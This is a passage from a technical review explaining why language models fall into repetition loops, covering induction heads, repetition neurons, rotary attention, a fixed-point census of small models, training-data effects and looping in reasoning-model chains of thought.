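1. A head in an earlier layer, the previous-token head, copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for C now also carries the information that B came before it.
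2. At the final B, the induction head gives most of its attention to the token whose vector matches "came after B". This is C, and the head raises C's logit.

If the model writes C, the text becomes ABCABC. The token that followed the earlier C was A, so the same mechanism now favours A, then B, then C again, and nothing in the mechanism ends the loop. The two heads sit in different layers, so small attention-only networks can have induction heads with two layers but not with one.

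Simple arithmetic suggests why the effect would grow with each copy and then level off. Imagine a head that gives a matching position w times as much weight as any other. The text consists of m tokens of ordinary prose followed by n copies of a sentence of L tokens. Leaving aside the unfinished copy, the share of attention that falls on matching positions is

nw / (nw + n(L − 1) + m)

With w = 50, L = 10 and m = 100, the share is 31% after one copy, 63% after five and 78% after twenty. It can never exceed 50/59, or about 85%, because each new copy adds nine non-matching tokens along with the matching one. Like the measured probabilities, the share rises quickly and then levels off below 1. But this is an idealised head, and a real model combines many heads and other components.

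The mechanism also explains why random strings reinforce themselves, since it depends only on matching text, not on meaning. It is useful because copying from earlier text lets a model reuse a person's name or follow a pattern in a list of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that disabling induction heads in small attention-only models impaired this ability to learn from the prompt. The review adds that the mechanism is more complicated in larger models.

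Copying is also less confined to a few attention heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) describes an earlier experiment that removed heads in order, starting with the weakest copiers. The model's copying ability declined almost in a straight line from the first removal. If only a few heads did the copying, removing the weakest should have made no difference at first.

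### Repetition neurons and repetition features

In each layer, after the attention heads have moved information between tokens, a feed-forward network processes each token's vector separately. The network's units are called neurons. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) looked for neurons that respond to loops in three English models (Gemma-2B, Pythia-2.8B and LLaMA-3.2-3B) and one Japanese model (LLM-jp-3-1.8B).

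They collected 1,000 looping texts from each model and measured how much each neuron's average activation changed from the 30 tokens before the loop began to the 30 tokens after. Only a few neurons had a large difference, and the strongest ones became more active as the repetition continued. The top 0.5% (about 1,500 of Gemma's 294,912 neurons) were concentrated in the last layer, with a smaller peak in the middle of the network.

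Hiraoka and Inui suggest that neurons in the middle layers detect a repeating pattern and those in the last layer make the model reproduce it. They infer this from the neurons' locations. They did not test the two groups separately, and they list the difference between them as an open question.

They did test whether the neurons as a whole contribute to loops. In 100 new looping texts per model, they set the neurons' activations to zero from the point where repetition began. This reduced the number of looping texts by up to 25%, or 35% with the most favourable settings, while switching off randomly chosen neurons had less effect. They also added 1.0 to each neuron's activation in texts that had not looped. This made more texts loop than doing the same to random neurons, but random neurons also produced many loops. The second result is weaker evidence that these neurons have a special role,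 because it suggests that almost any strong disturbance can make these models repeat themselves.

In one example, Gemma-2B was writing about stainless steel kitchen sinks when the intervention began. It finished its sentence, then copied sentences it had written before the intervention. The neurons seem to create a general tendency to copy earlier text. But most loops persisted when the neurons were off, so something else must be able to sustain them.

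Single neurons are awkward to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a tool for separating them. It is an additional network that learns to rebuild a model's activation vector x as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

The vector b is a constant, each d is a direction in the space of activations, and each f is a non-negative number that measures how strongly that direction is present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many directions at once, so only a few of the f's are above zero for any token. These directions are called features, and researchers can often tell what a feature stands for from the texts that activate it. They can also steer the model by adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations while the model is writing.

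Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective*, used this tool on GPT2-small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. To decide which layers to search, they gave the models eight prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and measured how much each layer contributed to predicting another "Jack" over an alternative such as "Jackson". The middle and final layers contributed most, which is roughly where the repetition neurons are. They then amplified one feature at a time in those layers, to between 1.5 and 2 times its original level, and classified it as a repetition feature if the resulting text scored above a threshold on a measure of repetition.

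Yao and colleagues report that turning up these features increased repetition, while turning up ordinary features did not. Much of that difference follows from how the features were selected, since a feature qualified only if turning it up produced repetitive text. They also report that turning the features down reduced repetition without harming the model's performance, which is more informative and supports a causal role. The layer search is less directly relevant to long loops, because repeating a single name is simpler than reproducing a 25-token sentence.

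It is not clear how the repetition neurons relate to the induction heads. In a survey of attacks that make models waste computation, *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe induction heads passing a copying signal to repetition neurons in later layers. Hiraoka and Inui's comparison only partly supports this. In Gemma-2B, they found that the heads and neurons were most common in some of the same layers, although the largest group of induction heads was in layer 14 of 18 and the largest group of neurons was in layer 18. They found no strong alignment between the two in Pythia or LLaMA.

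### The same loop from different causes

Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) make the strongest claim for a single mechanism in *Induction Head Toxicity Mechanistically Explains Repetition Curse in Large Language Models*. They argue that induction heads come to dominate the output during repetition and keep other heads from contributing, an effect they call "toxicity". The first author has withdrawn a newer version of the paper, dated December 2025, so the claim needs independent confirmation before anyone builds on it.

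It also fits poorly with an experiment by Mahaut and Franzon (2025) in *Repetitions are not all alike*. They mainly used the 1.4-billion-weight version of Pythia, a family of open models built for research. They gave it the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences and let it continue under greedy decoding. About 82% of the continuations fell into a loop, with cycles averaging about 25 tokens.

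Each loop was produced from two different prompts. One was the natural text up to the point where the first cycle began. The other was only the looping phrase, written twice, which led the model to continue the pattern as it would continue a list of examples. Both prompts led to exactly the same loop, so the words the model was producing could not explain any difference inside it.

After natural text, the model was confident from the first cycle, but after the bare examples its confidence started low and rose sharply around the second cycle. To compare the heads, Mahaut and Franzon trained a translation from each head's output to the vocabulary, which showed whether the head favoured the token that continued the loop or the most likely token that would break it.

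Two heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 9, promoted the loop in both conditions. After natural text they peaked two cycles late, by which time the text itself contained two copies of the phrase. Other heads promoted the loop in only one condition. A head in layer 8 promoted it after natural text but suppressed it after examples, while a head in layer 10 promoted it only after examples. Most heads contributed a little to natural loops. In the loops induced by examples, most heads contributed almost nothing, a few promoted the loop, and some increasingly promoted a token that would have broken it.

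Nucleus sampling also affected the two kinds of loop differently. When the prompt already contained several cycles, loops induced by examples continued with much the same words even at high values of p. Natural loops usually changed into loops of different words, so these runs had not recovered.

This is good evidence that identical loops can have different internal causes, but the researchers only read the heads' outputs. They did not disable any heads, so they have not shown that the loop in one condition depends on heads that the loop in the other does not need. The prompts also differ in how much ordinary prose comes before the loop, so one flexible mechanism might be responding differently to the two contexts. The conditions did become more alike in later cycles, and in the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the same two heads dominated in both.

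Responses to a disturbance differed even though the recent text was identical, so a researcher cannot identify a basin from the repeated phrase alone. This comes close to the dependence on route that Kelly proposed to test, although the earlier text differed. Repetition loops also have causes in the training data, which often contain long repetitive passages.

### Why one cycle resembles the last

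Copying explains how a phrase returns. *LoopGuard* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an argument for why the model's internal computation also settles down. The argument depends on how an attention head calculates its weights. For each token, the head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It scores an earlier token i by comparing i's key with the query of the newest token t. The scores determine the weights, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values.

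Many current models encode word order by rotary position embedding. They split each query and key into pairs of numbers, treat each pair as an arrow on a plane, and rotate it by an angle proportional to the token's position. When the head compares two rotated arrows, only the difference between their angles counts. The score is therefore

s(t, i) = Σⱼ qₜ⁽ʲ⁾ · R(ωⱼ(t − i)) kᵢ⁽ʲ⁾

where q and k are the query and key before rotation, j runs over the pairs, R is a rotation and ωⱼ is the speed at which pair j turns. The positions t and i enter only through the distance between them.

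Suppose the model repeats a phrase of P tokens and its queries and keys are nearly the same as one cycle earlier. Moving both tokens back by P leaves the distance between them unchanged, because (t − P) − (i − P) = t − i, so s(t, i) is nearly equal to s(t − P, i − P). Xu, Wu and colleagues prove a bound on the error that shrinks to zero as the differences between the queries and between the keys do. The model also caches the keys and values of past tokens, so the old copies stay unchanged and every cycle adds another near-duplicate. If the head attends mostly to the most recent text, its output hardly changes from one cycle to the next.

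The proof shows that a settled loop is consistent with itself. It starts from queries and keys that already repeat, so it cannot explain how the repetition began, and it doesn't show that a disturbed run would return to the loop. The paper only sketches an argument for that return, and the sketch assumes that small deviations from the loop shrink over time. This is close to the definition of an attractor, so the sketch assumes what a basin claim would have to establish.

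Loops do not require rotary position encoding. GPT-2 uses a learned vector for each absolute position, and it also loops readily under greedy decoding. The key-value cache isn't a separate cause either, as long as it keeps the keys and values of all past tokens. Earlier tokens cannot attend to later ones, so a model that recomputed these keys and values at every step would get the same ones, apart from rounding.

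Discarding cache entries can change whether a model loops, because it changes which earlier tokens the model can use. Some systems save memory by keeping only the tokens that have received the most attention, and in a loop these may be the repeated ones. Xu, Wu and colleagues tested the effect on prompts designed to cause loops, using greedy decoding and an output limit of 2,500 tokens. They counted a run as a loop if its text was highly repetitive and nearly reached the limit. On prompts asking for recursive self-correction, Qwen3-1.7B looped in 93.5% of runs with the full cache and 99.8% when it kept only 1,024 entries chosen by attention. For Llama3.2-1B, the figures were 94.7% and 100%. On prompts asking for structured data, every run looped with either cache.

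## Which inputs lead to repetition

Xu, Wu and colleagues wrote their prompts to cause loops, so the high rates they found don't show how common such inputs are. If a basin is a set of starting states, we would like to know which inputs lie inside it and what share of all inputs they make up. Nobody can test every input, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ texts of 100 tokens. Researchers have instead either shrunk the state until a random sample can represent all starting points, or collected inputs that failed and looked for what they have in common.

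### A census of two-token starts

Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition*, reduces the state to two tokens. The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw two tokens at random from the model's vocabulary.
2. Give the model these two tokens and nothing else, and take the likeliest next token.
3. Drop the older token, so that the remaining one and the new one form the next state.
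4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 and record where the trajectory ends.

In symbols, the rule is

xₜ₊₁ = argmaxₓ p(x | xₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where argmax picks the token x with the highest probability. A fixed point is a token that the model predicts again after seeing it twice, such as a newline that leads to endless blank lines. The fraction φ is the share of 96 random starts that end in a fixed point.

This small system fits the textbook picture of basins better than an ordinary run does. Its state never grows and its rule is deterministic, so a token that repeats forever is a true fixed point with a true basin. φ estimates the fraction of two-token states in such basins, with a standard error of at most about 0.05.

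Vera Zúñiga also records the modal share, the fraction of starts that end at the single most common endpoint. A model counts as a "funnel" if φ and the modal share are both at least 0.30, which means many different starts lead to one self-repeating token. It counts as "none" if φ is at most 0.10. Eight of the 17 models in the census are funnels, with φ between 0.328 and 1.000. They come from seven model families and were trained on five text collections. A second census with new random starts put all 17 models in the same classes.

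A model with a low φ can still loop often. There are only finitely many pairs of tokens, so every trajectory must eventually return to a pair it has already visited and repeat from there. If φ is zero, the loops contain more than one token. In an earlier test, Vera Zúñiga found in *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* (2026) that pythia-410m sent 18 of 24 random starts to the newline, while gpt2-medium had no such fixed point and its starts ended at 11 different tokens. Yet Holtzman and colleagues found that nearly three quarters of GPT-2 Large's greedy continuations looped. Conversely, the natural loops that Mahaut and Franzon collected from Pythia had cycles of about 25 tokens rather than one.

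### Arriving and staying

One comparison in the census holds the training text fixed. All seven models in the table were trained on The Pile, a large public collection of mostly English text, and models in the same size group have similar numbers of weights. Pythia and GPT-Neo are transformers, and RWKV and Mamba are recurrent models, which carry a fixed-size memory from token to token.

| Size group | Model | φ | Modal share | Most common endpoint |
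|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 400 million | pythia-410m | 0.458 | 0.453 | newline |
| | rwkv-4-430m | 0.010 | 0.521 | "time" |
| | mamba-370m | 0.010 | 0.823 | "first" |
| About 150 million | pythia-160m | 0.432 | 0.432 | newline |
| | gpt-neo-125m | 0.052 | 0.464 | "side" |
| | rwkv-4-169m | 0.000 | 0.474 | newline |
| | mamba-130m | 0.000 | 0.573 | "The" |

Only the Pythia models are funnels. The most important comparison is between pythia-160m and gpt-neo-125m. Both are transformers from the same laboratory, so the contrast between transformers and recurrent models cannot explain why they differ. The two families also differ at other sizes. Four Pythia models with 70 million to 1 billion weights scored between 0.365 and 0.802, while three GPT-Neo models with 125 million to 2.7 billion weights scored between 0.000 and 0.052.

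Vera Zúñiga explains these scores by splitting φ into two factors:

φ ≈ (share of starts that reach the most common endpoint) × (whether that endpoint continues itself)

The second factor is close to 1 for Pythia and close to 0 for GPT-Neo. In the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-Neo model, 59% of starts end at the newline, more than in pythia-160m, but φ is only 0.036 because the model doesn't keep writing newlines. A state is an attractor only if runs stay in it, so counting how often runs reach a state isn't enough to identify one.

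The paper also suggests that the training text determines where trajectories go and that something in the trained network determines whether they stay there. The evidence is thin. Six of the seven Pythia and GPT-Neo models reach the newline, but four of those six are Pythias. In the size-matched table, only three of the seven models reach it, and the other four end at four different words. A trajectory that keeps moving also strictly has no endpoint, so the effect of the training text is easier to interpret for Pythia than for GPT-Neo.

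### What a longer window or a short prompt changes

The two-token window makes the census possible but limits how far its results apply to normal use. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) repeated the census on six models with windows of 2, 4, 8 and 16 tokens. At two tokens, φ ranged from 0.22 to 0.70. At 16 tokens, it was 0.000 for four models and at most 0.10 for a fifth model. Most prompts are longer than 16 tokens, so for most of these models the basins found in the census have disappeared at ordinary prompt lengths.

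A short prompt can have an equally large effect. Vera Zúñiga placed the same nine-token fragment of a table of contents before the two-token window at every step:

| Model | φ without the fragment | φ with the fragment |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3-1B-Base | 0.214 | 0.979 |
| Minerva-3B-base | 0.328 | 1.000 |
| pythia-410m-deduped | 0.427 | 0.016 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 0.510 | 0.000 |
| SmolLM-1.7B | 0.562 | 0.000 |
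| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 0.573 | 0.005 |

With the fragment added, almost every start led to repetition in two models, and almost none did in the other four. A different fragment from the same source raised φ for Qwen1.5-1.8B to 0.979, whereas the first had lowered it to zero, so the direction of the effect depends on the combination of model and prompt. The number of added tokens doesn't explain the direction. In one model, φ was 0.948 with nothing added, 0.005 with a single token that marks the beginning of a text, 1.000 with nine tokens of prose, and 0.000 with nine tokens of chat formatting. Vera Zúñiga proposed five general patterns for these effects and withdrew all of them after testing more models or texts.

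Because random pairs of tokens are unlike anything a person would type, Vera Zúñiga ran a control with neighbouring pairs from real text. In all six models, adding the beginning-of-text token moved φ in the same direction as it had with random pairs. The starting values of φ were less stable, and one model's was 0.271 lower than with random pairs.

The measurement may also reflect the procedure more than the model. *What Iterated Self-Feeding Probes of Language Models Measure* describes an example in which a model repeatedly rewrote a ring of tokens in place. The ring's behaviour changed sharply at a critical temperature. Vera Zúñiga measured that temperature to three decimal places and for four months took the change to be a property of language models, but it came from the ring. The paper's remedy is to vary the model with the procedure fixed, then vary the procedure with the model fixed.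 φ changes in both cases, so it describes a model together with a window and a prompt.

One independent researcher wrote all three papers. The models studied are small, and many are several years old. It is unknown whether φ predicts how often a model loops in ordinary generation, or whether today's large models have such fixed points.

### Training data or the trained network

Researchers disagree about why some states lead to repetition. One view places the cause in the text from which models learn. Fu, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Repetition Problem in Text Generation*, trace it to language itself. They study a simplified model in which each word depends only on the word before it. If B(i, j) is the probability that word j follows word i, the inflow of j is

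inflow(j) = Σᵢ B(i, j)

A word's inflow is the sum of its probabilities of following each word in the vocabulary. Unlike the probabilities of all the words that can follow a given word, which add up to at most 1, this sum can be much larger. If "of" follows each of 300 different words half the time, its inflow is at least 150. Many different words can then lead back to "of", and each return can begin a loop.

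To measure the overall tendency to repeat, Fu and colleagues define

R = Σₖ tr(B²ᵏ) / (ζn)ᵏ

Each diagonal entry of B²ᵏ is the probability of being back at the same word after 2k steps, long enough for two rounds of a k-word loop. The trace, tr, adds these probabilities over all words. The number ζn is the average number of words that can follow a given word, so loops count for less when the text has more ways to continue. Under greedy decoding, ζn is 1 and R can become infinite. Fu and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, R has an upper limit that rises with inflow.

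A higher upper limit on R doesn't make R itself higher, so the proof shows that low inflow limits repetition but not that high inflow causes it. To extend the result to real language models, the paper assumes that the probabilities at each step differ from the simplified model's by small random amounts that average to zero. This assumption describes loops poorly, because each copy of a sentence in a loop raises the probability of the next.

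Fu and colleagues also tried to reduce repetition by merging pairs such as "involved in" into single tokens, which removes some of the transitions into high-inflow words. In sampled text, the share of words in repeated snippets fell from 41% to 29%, compared with 32% for their best nucleus-sampling setting. Human raters barely distinguished the methods. They gave repetition scores of 3.40 to the new encoding and 3.34 to greedy decoding, even though 92% of the greedy text consisted of repeated snippets. The questionnaire may have been too insensitive.

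Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, provide stronger evidence for the role of data because they trained models on different texts. Their main measure is the share of word pairs in a text that are repeats:

rep-2 = 1 − (number of distinct pairs) / (number of pairs)

"The cat sat and the cat ran" has six pairs of adjacent words, one of which repeats an earlier pair, so its rep-2 is 1/6, or 17%. Li and colleagues sorted each of five datasets by rep-2, split it into six parts with equal numbers of words, and trained a GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text repeated themselves more, and the models' output was more than ten times as repetitive as their training text. More repetitive texts may also differ in subject and style, so this result alone doesn't establish that repetition in the training text is the cause.

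They therefore trained further models on complete datasets but hid many of the repeated phrases from the models' attention. On Wikipedia text, this reduced rep-2 in greedy output from 47% to 10%, compared with 4% in human writing. Hiding the same number of random words reduced it only to 38%. Hiding repeated phrases also made the models worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity from 22 to 28, because people repeat names and topics and a good model has to predict those repetitions.

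Li and colleagues used the same approach to test the inflow theory. Merging all high-inflow pairs lowered rep-2 from 47% to 42%. Merging only the repetitive ones, about a quarter as much text, lowered it to 44%, while merging an equal amount of randomly chosen high-inflow pairs raised it to 52%. Inflow apparently matters mostly because high-inflow pairs are often repetitive.

In the census, the most common endpoint was in the top tenth of the vocabulary by inflow in 12 of the 13 models that Vera Zúñiga could compare, as Fu and colleagues would predict. But common words have high inflow simply because they are common. Among the 50 tokens closest to it in frequency, the endpoint's median inflow rank was at the 32nd percentile, below the 50th expected by chance.

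Another view is that repetition comes from parts of the trained network, such as induction heads and repetition neurons. The census seems to support this view, because Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained on the same text and still differ. However, it cannot refute the training experiments. Li and colleagues kept the model design fixed and changed the data, while Vera Zúñiga kept the data fixed and compared designs. If repetition depends on both data and design, each study should find a difference. The census contradicts only the claim that training text alone determines the outcome, and only for φ, not for repetition in generated text.

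The census also doesn't show which part of the network is responsible. Pythia and GPT-Neo also differ in their training schedules, data order, tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens) and other details. These choices weren't randomized, so any of them could explain the gap. The closest thing to a data experiment in the census is a pair of Pythia models, one of which was trained on a copy of The Pile with near-duplicates removed. Their φ values are similar, 0.458 and 0.427. But the cleaned copy was smaller and both models were trained on about the same amount of text, so much of the cleaned data was used twice, which reintroduced repetition in another form.

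The training experiments don't rule out the network as a cause either. When Li and colleagues hid repeated phrases, their models had fewer chances to learn copying, which may have reduced looping by weakening the attention heads that sustain it. Vera Zúñiga cites a 2026 study by Aoyama and Wilcox in which the frequency of repeated word pairs in training text determined whether induction heads formed. Repetitive data may thus create the heads that later produce loops, in which case the two views describe different stages of one process. A direct test would be to train both the Pythia and the GPT-Neo designs on more and less repetitive text, with the same tokenizer and data order, and measure how often each of the four models loops.

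### Rare tokens and nonsense

A model can fail on some inputs because it has hardly ever seen them. Developers usually build the tokenizer before they train the model, often from different text, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that almost never occur in training. Researchers call these glitch tokens because they can cause strange behaviour in a model that otherwise works well. The best-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp".

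*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents an automatic way to find under-trained tokens. A model stores a vector for each token, and training changes the vectors of rare tokens in recognisable ways, for example by leaving them unusually short. Land and Bartolo ranked tokens by such signs, took the top 2%, and gave the model prompts that would make it repeat almost any normal token. They confirmed a token as under-trained if the model's probability of repeating it stayed below 1%. The method found 14 such tokens in Pythia 6.7B, 67 in GPT-2 XL, 556 in Llama 3 8B and 3,161 in Gemma 2B. Pythia probably has so few because its tokenizer and model were trained on the same text.

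This test shows that the model cannot write the token, but not what happens after the model reads it, so the listed glitch tokens are only candidate triggers for a basin. Land and Bartolo mention false and garbled output as possible effects but did not measure whether a run recovers. Glitch tokens also cannot explain the high φ values in the census, because if they make up 1% of a vocabulary, only about two of 96 random pairs will contain one.

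Nonsensical questions can also lead to repetition, even when every token is familiar. Hammouri, Derya and Sunar (2024), in *Non-Halting Queries*, came across endless loops while asking random, meaningless questions of a system that looks up documents before it answers. They then proved a condition under which such a loop never ends. Suppose a model with a context window of w tokens uses greedy decoding and begins to repeat a cycle of c tokens after generating b others. If the cycle is still going after b + c + w tokens, it will continue forever.

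A greedy model whose sliding window holds only the last w tokens will loop forever once it has repeated a c-token cycle for w + c tokens. After the first w of those tokens, the window contains only the cycle. After c more, it contains exactly the same w tokens again, and a greedy model given the same input produces the same output. With a window of 8,000 tokens and a 25-token cycle that began after 500 tokens, the loop is permanent once the output reaches 8,525 tokens. The census is the special case in which w is 2.

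The theorem applies only if the system drops the oldest tokens when the window is full, but many systems stop generating at that point. Windows can also hold up to a million tokens, so an operator's token limit will usually end a loop long before it could be shown to be permanent. The theorem provides a sufficient test for a trap under greedy decoding, but it doesn't predict which questions will lead to one.

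### When a model runs out of answers

Ordinary questions can also lead to repetition if they ask for more than the model knows. In *From Loops to Oops*, Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024) propose that repetition is a fallback for when a model lacks the knowledge to continue. They wrote 95 questions with at most 15 correct answers each, such as one asking for the colours of the Olympic rings, and asked models for 25 answers to each. They classified each item a model listed as correct, false or a repeat of an earlier item.

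Within the Pythia family, small models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones invented more answers. This was still true when the prompt no longer asked for 25 items. From the smaller to the larger models, the average number of repeats fell from 16.4 to 9.7, and the number of false items rose from 2.9 to 6.2. Pythia-6.9B also mainly repeated items early in its training, after 2 to 4 billion tokens, and later gave more correct answers and more false ones. The pattern was the same for questions about made-up people, with larger models inventing more.

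Raising the temperature reduced repetition in Pythia-12B, but the model gave more false items and fewer correct ones. A program that counts only repeats would record this as an improvement. This is a serious problem for any map of error basins based on repetition alone, because a change that appears to shrink a basin may only replace repetition with errors that are harder to detect.

Within a single list, models usually gave correct answers first, then false ones, then repeats. The design explains part of this order, since the correct answers must run out and an item must appear once before it can be repeated, but it doesn't explain why models switch from inventing items to repeating them. This switch suggests that repetition can depend on the length of the list as well as the question.

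Ivgi and colleagues created uncertainty through their choice of questions but did not measure it inside the models. The lists also became longer and more uniform as the models ran out of answers, and uniform text by itself encourages copying. Comparing these lists with equally long ones that the models can recite accurately, such as the fifty US states, would help to separate the effect of uncertainty from that of long, uniform text. The study also doesn't show that the models were unable to stop repeating, because it counted repeated items and did not test whether the models could return to useful answers.

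In 2025, a question about the seahorse emoji, which did not exist, spread online. When asked to show it, some chatbots replied that it existed, produced a fish or a horse, retracted the answer and tried again, sometimes dozens of times. The question makes sense and contains no rare tokens, but it has a false premise. Most of the evidence is screenshots that people shared because the failures were funny, so they are weak evidence of how often runs went wrong or whether they stayed wrong. The attempts may also have varied too much for a test of exact repetition to detect.

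## Loops in chains of thought

A reasoning model can retract and retry for tens of thousands of tokens, both on ordinary mathematics problems and on questions with a false premise. In a December 2025 paper, later an ICML 2026 spotlight, Pipis and colleagues measured how often such runs end in word-for-word repetition. They tested nine open reasoning models on the 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students. They ran each model 20 times on each problem at each temperature, with a limit of 30,000 tokens per run. They counted a run as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

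All nine models looped at low temperatures. The table gives the rates under greedy decoding, with a stricter count beside them.

| Model | Runs with a sequence occurring at least 20 times | At least 60 times |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% | 72% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% | 41% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% | 22% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% | 41% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% | 41% |
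| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% | 42% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% | 27% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% | 9% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% | 3% |

The stricter count matters because a run can meet the criterion even if it is no longer looping when its budget ends. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, 15% of runs contained between 20 and 59 copies. In those runs, the cycle may have been long, the loop may have begun late, or the model may have left the loop. The rates are therefore close to capture probabilities for most of the models, but not all.

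Developers made most of these models by distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model on text written by a larger "teacher". The two OpenThinker3 models are students of QwQ-32B. A student that reproduced its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop equally often, yet OpenThinker3-1.5B loops in 30% of greedy runs and QwQ-32B in 4%. Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause of loops. This is sound, but we can't infer the size of the errors from the size of the gap. Greedy decoding always picks the top-ranked token, so a tiny shift in probability between two close candidates can lead the student to generate text that its teacher never would.

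Harder problems generally caused more loops. With problems ranked by how often a model solved them at a temperature of 0.8, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of greedy runs on the hardest third and 13% on the easiest third. The two Phi-4 models showed the opposite pattern. They often find the answer, present it, and then repeat a sentence such as "We'll produce answer in plain text" until they reach the token limit. This apparently explains why they loop more on easy problems, where they find the answer more often.

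A small test by Farid also suggests that difficulty matters. The tiny reasoning model Qwen3-0.6B produced no exact loop on 18 school-level word problems, although the 1,024-token limit left little room for one to develop.

### One text, two models

Pipis and colleagues tested whether a loop depends on the text or on the model by cutting failed traces short and letting both student and teacher continue them. One trace came from a problem in which someone divides the letters A to L at random into six pairs, writes each pair in alphabetical order as a two-letter word, and sorts the six words. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G.

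OpenThinker3-1.5B first counted the possible pairings correctly. It then derived several times, with different phrasing, that each word is a sorted pair, and finally collapsed into repeating phrases such as "the word is the pair sorted". From the text just before this final loop, all five of the student's greedy continuations looped and none of the teacher's five did, so this text is in an error basin for the student but not for the teacher.

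Another trace shows that the text matters as well. The task was to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The student correctly found that the digits in the odd places and those in the even places must each add up to 18. It then set aside the last digit, E, which is in an even place, but still required the other three even-place digits to add up to 18. E would then have to be 0, which is not one of the allowed digits.

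The student restarted about five more times, each time making the same mistake and reaching the same contradiction. It eventually left this loop by incorrectly changing an equation, and began to work through the possible values of E. For E = 2, it had to find every set of three remaining digits that adds up to 17. It found all three sets, but then repeated one line of the check, "7 + 6 + 4 = 17, 7 + 5 + 5 = no", until the end of its output.

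The researchers cut this trace at the first contradiction and again at the start of the final loop. They sampled 50 continuations from each model at two temperatures and had GPT-5 judge whether each one made real progress.

| Cut | Model | Greedy continuations | Progress at T = 0.7 | Progress at T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contradiction | student | leave after two or three more rounds, then loop elsewhere | 19 of 50 | 21 of 50 |
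| First contradiction | teacher | all five correct the mistake | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Start of final loop | student | loop | 10 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
| Start of final loop | teacher | all five loop | 34 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

Under greedy decoding, the teacher always recovers from the earlier cut and never from the later one. It rarely loops in its own runs, but the text the student wrote between the two cuts is enough to make it loop. Pipis and colleagues suggest that confused earlier text may lead even a capable model to continue in the same way.

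These two cuts are a crude way to locate a basin's boundary, but they do not measure capture probability, because the sampled continuations were only 1,000 tokens long at the first cut and 2,000 at the second. A run that had made no progress by then might still recover, and one that had made progress might loop later, as the student's greedy runs did.

### How a hard step loses to an easy one

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that errors in learning could produce loops, the first of which they call "risk aversion". At some point in its reasoning, a model can either take a step that makes progress but is hard to identify, or do something easy, such as restating a known fact. If the model cannot tell which hard step is right, it spreads its probability over several candidates, and the easy step ends up more likely than any one of them.

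The derivation uses a simple training set. There are n kinds of context, all equally common, and each has its own correct hard step. In every context, the teacher takes the correct hard step with probability 1 − p and the easy step with probability p. The student cannot distinguish the contexts, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them: q₀ for the easy step and q₁ to qₙ for the hard ones. Training maximises the average log-probability of what the teacher wrote:

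L = p log q₀ + ((1 − p)/n) × (log q₁ + … + log qₙ)

The probabilities must add up to 1. At the maximum, the slope of L with respect to each probability is therefore the same number μ, which gives

p / q₀ = μ and (1 − p) / (n qᵢ) = μ

Adding up the probabilities gives μ = 1, so

q₀ = p and qᵢ = (1 − p)/n

Suppose the easy step has probability p = 0.3 and the remaining 0.7 is split evenly among n candidates for the hard step. With five candidates, each gets 0.14, so greedy decoding picks the easy step and repeats. With two, each gets 0.35 and the model moves on, though perhaps in the wrong direction. Greedy decoding picks the easy step whenever n is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 2.33 here, so three candidates are enough to cause repetition. The teacher, which distinguishes the contexts, gives the right step the full 0.7 and would never repeat under greedy decoding.

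The student still assigns the hard steps a combined probability of 0.7. When sampled at T = 1, it repeats no more often than the teacher. Greedy decoding picks the easy step only because the 0.7 is divided among several hard steps, each less likely than the easy one. This produces a loop only if the easy step also returns the model to much the same decision.

This is difficult to apply to real text because a model chooses tokens rather than whole steps. If all five hard steps begin with "So", that token has their combined probability of 0.7, and greedy decoding picks it. The mechanism then works only if the candidate steps differ in their first words, or if the choice comes up again later in the sentence. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they could not list every possible step in a real trace and measure its probability. They found that in real traces the teacher gives more probability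 to progress than the student does, which fits the mechanism but would fit others too.

### A maze with one hard turn

The idea was tested on an artificial maze task, based on one by Bachmann and Nagarajan, in which every step is a single token. The maze is a star-shaped graph. A start node leads to a central root, and five separate paths lead from the root to five end points, one of which is the goal. The model reads a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and then writes a walk from start to goal. In the training examples, each move goes one step toward the goal with probability 0.7 or jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

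The only hard choice is at the root. At every other node, the model can look up the single way forward in the list. To choose at the root, it would have to follow a whole path to see where it ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan found that transformers fail to learn this from next-token training, so they give each exit about the same probability. Jumping back to the start is always easy. The proposition therefore predicts a probability of 0.14 for each exit and 0.3 for the jump.

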